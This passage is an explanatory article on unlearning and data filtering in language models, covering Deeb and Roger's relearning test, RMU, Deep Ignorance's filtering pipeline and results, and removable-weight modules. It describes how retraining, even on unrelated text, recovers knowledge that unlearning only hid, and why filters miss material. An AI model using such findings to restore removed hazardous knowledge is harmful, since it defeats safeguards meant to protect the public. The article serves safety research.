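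Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits the weights reveal about the answer. If it is zero, someone who could read the weights perfectly would still have to guess between the two years.

Nobody can calculate I for a real model, so Deeb and Roger look for signs that it is above zero:

1. They collect facts that the model has learned and that give no clue to one another. Learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.
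2. They apply an unlearning method to all of these facts.
3. They retrain the altered model on four-fifths of them.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth, which is 157 multiple-choice questions.

The retraining data doesn't include the answers to those 157 questions, so if the model now gets them right, the answers must have been in its weights all along. Unlearning had only trained it to fail on questions of this kind, and retraining reversed that for the whole set. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on made-up birthdays for some invented people, then asked it about others it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

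They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. One minimises

loss = −(loss on the facts to forget) + α × (loss on other text)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted facts. The second term protects everything else the model has learned, and α sets the balance between the two terms. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disrupts the model's activations on text about the unwanted subject and holds them steady on other text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

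Deeb and Roger report the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. This rate overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also earns marks. If the original model scores 80%, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25%, a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there.

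The researchers also taught the model invented birthdays in a round of extra training and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, about what guessing would produce. An earlier draft had reported that these birthdays came back too, but the data had accidentally given some names two different dates. Tests that use freshly added facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for erasure requests, which usually concern something the model learned in its original training.

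If retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget brings back the others, those were only hidden, but facts that don't return may be either gone or better hidden. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some might not bring back the others. The test did work in one difficult case they tried, in which they stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the first half hadn't changed, and retraining raised it to 83%.

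### Later unlearning methods

In tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly retrained models on the removed subject as a whole. This makes it harder to tell recovered knowledge from new learning, unless they also retrain a filtered model, which has to learn most of the subject for the first time.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) made that comparison with small models trained on English Wikipedia. The models trained without biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model. The full training data contained only about 137 million such tokens, so these models were learning biology almost from scratch. A model trained on biology and then treated with RMU needed 13 million.

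A newer method, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over possible next words when the text concerns the unwanted subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed its effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes current techniques in general as fragile. Researchers are still looking for a method that survives retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes one, but neither of the other two papers included it in its comparisons.

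### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether filtering could protect an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They filtered the training data as follows:

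1. A language model read about 15,000 papers on the target subject and picked out technical terms that ordinary text rarely contains. After further checks, the list had 6,178 terms.
2. Software searched some 410 million documents for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. The "strong" filter deleted all the rest. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage, which used more scientific text, a small classifier read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

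Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each.

WMDP-Bio has a weakness, which is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model doesn't see the options, and the software checks which answer it finds most likely. Guessing scores 25% on both. These are the results, in percent:

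| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target subject, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Target subject, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests, but some remaining knowledge would produce the same result. The unfiltered model also hadn't learned much to begin with, since a Llama model of similar size scored 65% on the questions with options. Filtering hardly changed general ability, and the weak filter's higher average comes mainly from one reading test.

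O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on papers about the target subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps. The team concedes that this isn't much training, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good material on a truly dangerous subject would be harder to obtain than computing power, but they didn't test that.

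A second kind of retraining gives better evidence that knowledge is absent. The researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target subject. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted subjects, quickly began answering the target questions again, while the filtered models didn't improve. Since the Wikipedia text hadn't taught the circuit-broken models the answers, the models must already have contained them, by the same reasoning as in Deeb and Roger's test.

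A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the team retrained the models and then supplied the abstracts with the questions. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help. That is true of a single abstract, but a model might still help someone who couldn't understand it.

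### Weights set aside for removal

A model can still learn from documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the effect of such documents by controlling where a model stores what it learns about a subject. In each block of layers, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. For some of the other articles, they switched those weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

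Unlabelled biology articles could change any weight, but experiments suggest that they mostly change the reserved ones, presumably because the network already relies on those for biology. The team measured this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

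The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology after the removal, as many as the most strictly filtered model did. The method slowed training on other subjects by about 5%. Both models were tiny by current standards, with 64 million and 254 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues tried a related design on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), which a developer can switch on or off for each customer. One training run therefore yields 16 combinations, and a virology laboratory could have a module that the public doesn't. They measured what was left of a subject by its compute ratio:

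compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / its full training

When the researchers labelled all the data, the modules worked about as well as filtering. When they labelled only half, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modules. A ratio of 0.85 means the filtered models predicted text on subjects they were supposed to lack as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. The modules' ratio of 0.60 is also far from zero, although some of it reflects general knowledge of English, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

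*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone.

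That second figure, 100,000 tokens, is far smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results aren't directly comparable because *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions, not loss. 100,000 tokens is less than one novel, too little for any model to learn much medicine. The filtered model probably learned mostly the style and layout of medical papers, which lowers the loss without giving it many new facts. Whether a model is said to have "relearned" a subject therefore depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

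### A reason to believe that something is absent

When questions, probes and extraction attempts fail to find a fact in a model, a better method might still find it. Filtering the training data, by contrast, gives a reason to expect the fact to be absent. If no training document contained an arbitrary fact, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, the model had nowhere to learn it.

The strength of this reason depends on how much the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues report that their list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set. But those documents were papers of the kind that had supplied the terms, rewritten versions of such papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged. The test set couldn't contain a relevant web page that the list had missed, so the 98% is weak evidence about how many such pages there were.

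A model may also work out a removed fact from the remaining data. If a developer deletes every document that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the model can still infer it from one page that puts the tower on the Champ de Mars and another that puts the Champ de Mars in Paris. Glarou and Jaggi warn that even after careful selection, a model can still learn about a subject from the data that remains. Filtering is therefore more convincing for an isolated detail than for a subject that overlaps with many others. It also appears to work less well on behaviour than on facts. Other teams found that filtering out abusive text didn't reliably make models harder to misuse, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because abuse doesn't require rare information.

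Retraining can test a developer's claim to have filtered a subject out of a model's training data. If the model learns the subject about as slowly as one that was never trained on it, the filter probably worked. If the subject comes back after a little unrelated training, the filter failed. An outsider can run this test on an open-weight model, but usually not on a closed one. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

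It's also unclear whether these results hold for larger models, because the largest model any of these teams trained on filtered data had 6.9 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subject widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But larger models may also be better at inferring the removed material from what remains, and these experiments can't show which effect would dominate in the largest commercial models.

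### What else the filter removes

The main objection to filtering is that it removes useful science along with the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter deleted any document that contained two terms from a list that included "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". In their test set, fewer than half of the documents that the list flagged were relevant. A looser filter, which deleted a document only if a classifier rated it more likely than not to be relevant, removed 0.9% of the documents from the main stage of training, while the strong filter removed 8.4%. If that classifier was right, most of what the strong filter removed was harmless.

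The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* showed little damage, but a model could become worse at, say, vaccine research with hardly any effect on its scores. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering on this scale may have effects that standard tests don't pick up. The damage can also spread to a neighbouring subject. In Glarou and Jaggi's 1-billion-parameter model, filtering out medicine raised the loss on the correct answers to biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones, while the loss on general questions barely changed. Roland and colleagues accept that separating wanted from unwanted abilities cleanly may be impossible where the two overlap heavily.

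Filtering also has to happen before training. A developer that discovers a problem in a finished model has to train another one, and a developer that wants five versions with different subjects removed has to train five. Removable modules avoid most of this extra training, but only for subjects the developer thought of in advance. Unlearning takes much less computation and can address problems discovered later, so it is worth continuing to work on despite its poor record.

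The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering could be an advantage for a closed model. They suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to everyone and give only vetted users a database of the missing science, which the model could read as it answers. That might be enough for looking up a result, but possibly not for research that needs a broad grasp of the field. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject after the main training may work less well than including it from the start. They would keep two versions of the model, a complete one for trusted researchers and one for everyone else with the weights reserved for that subject set to zero.
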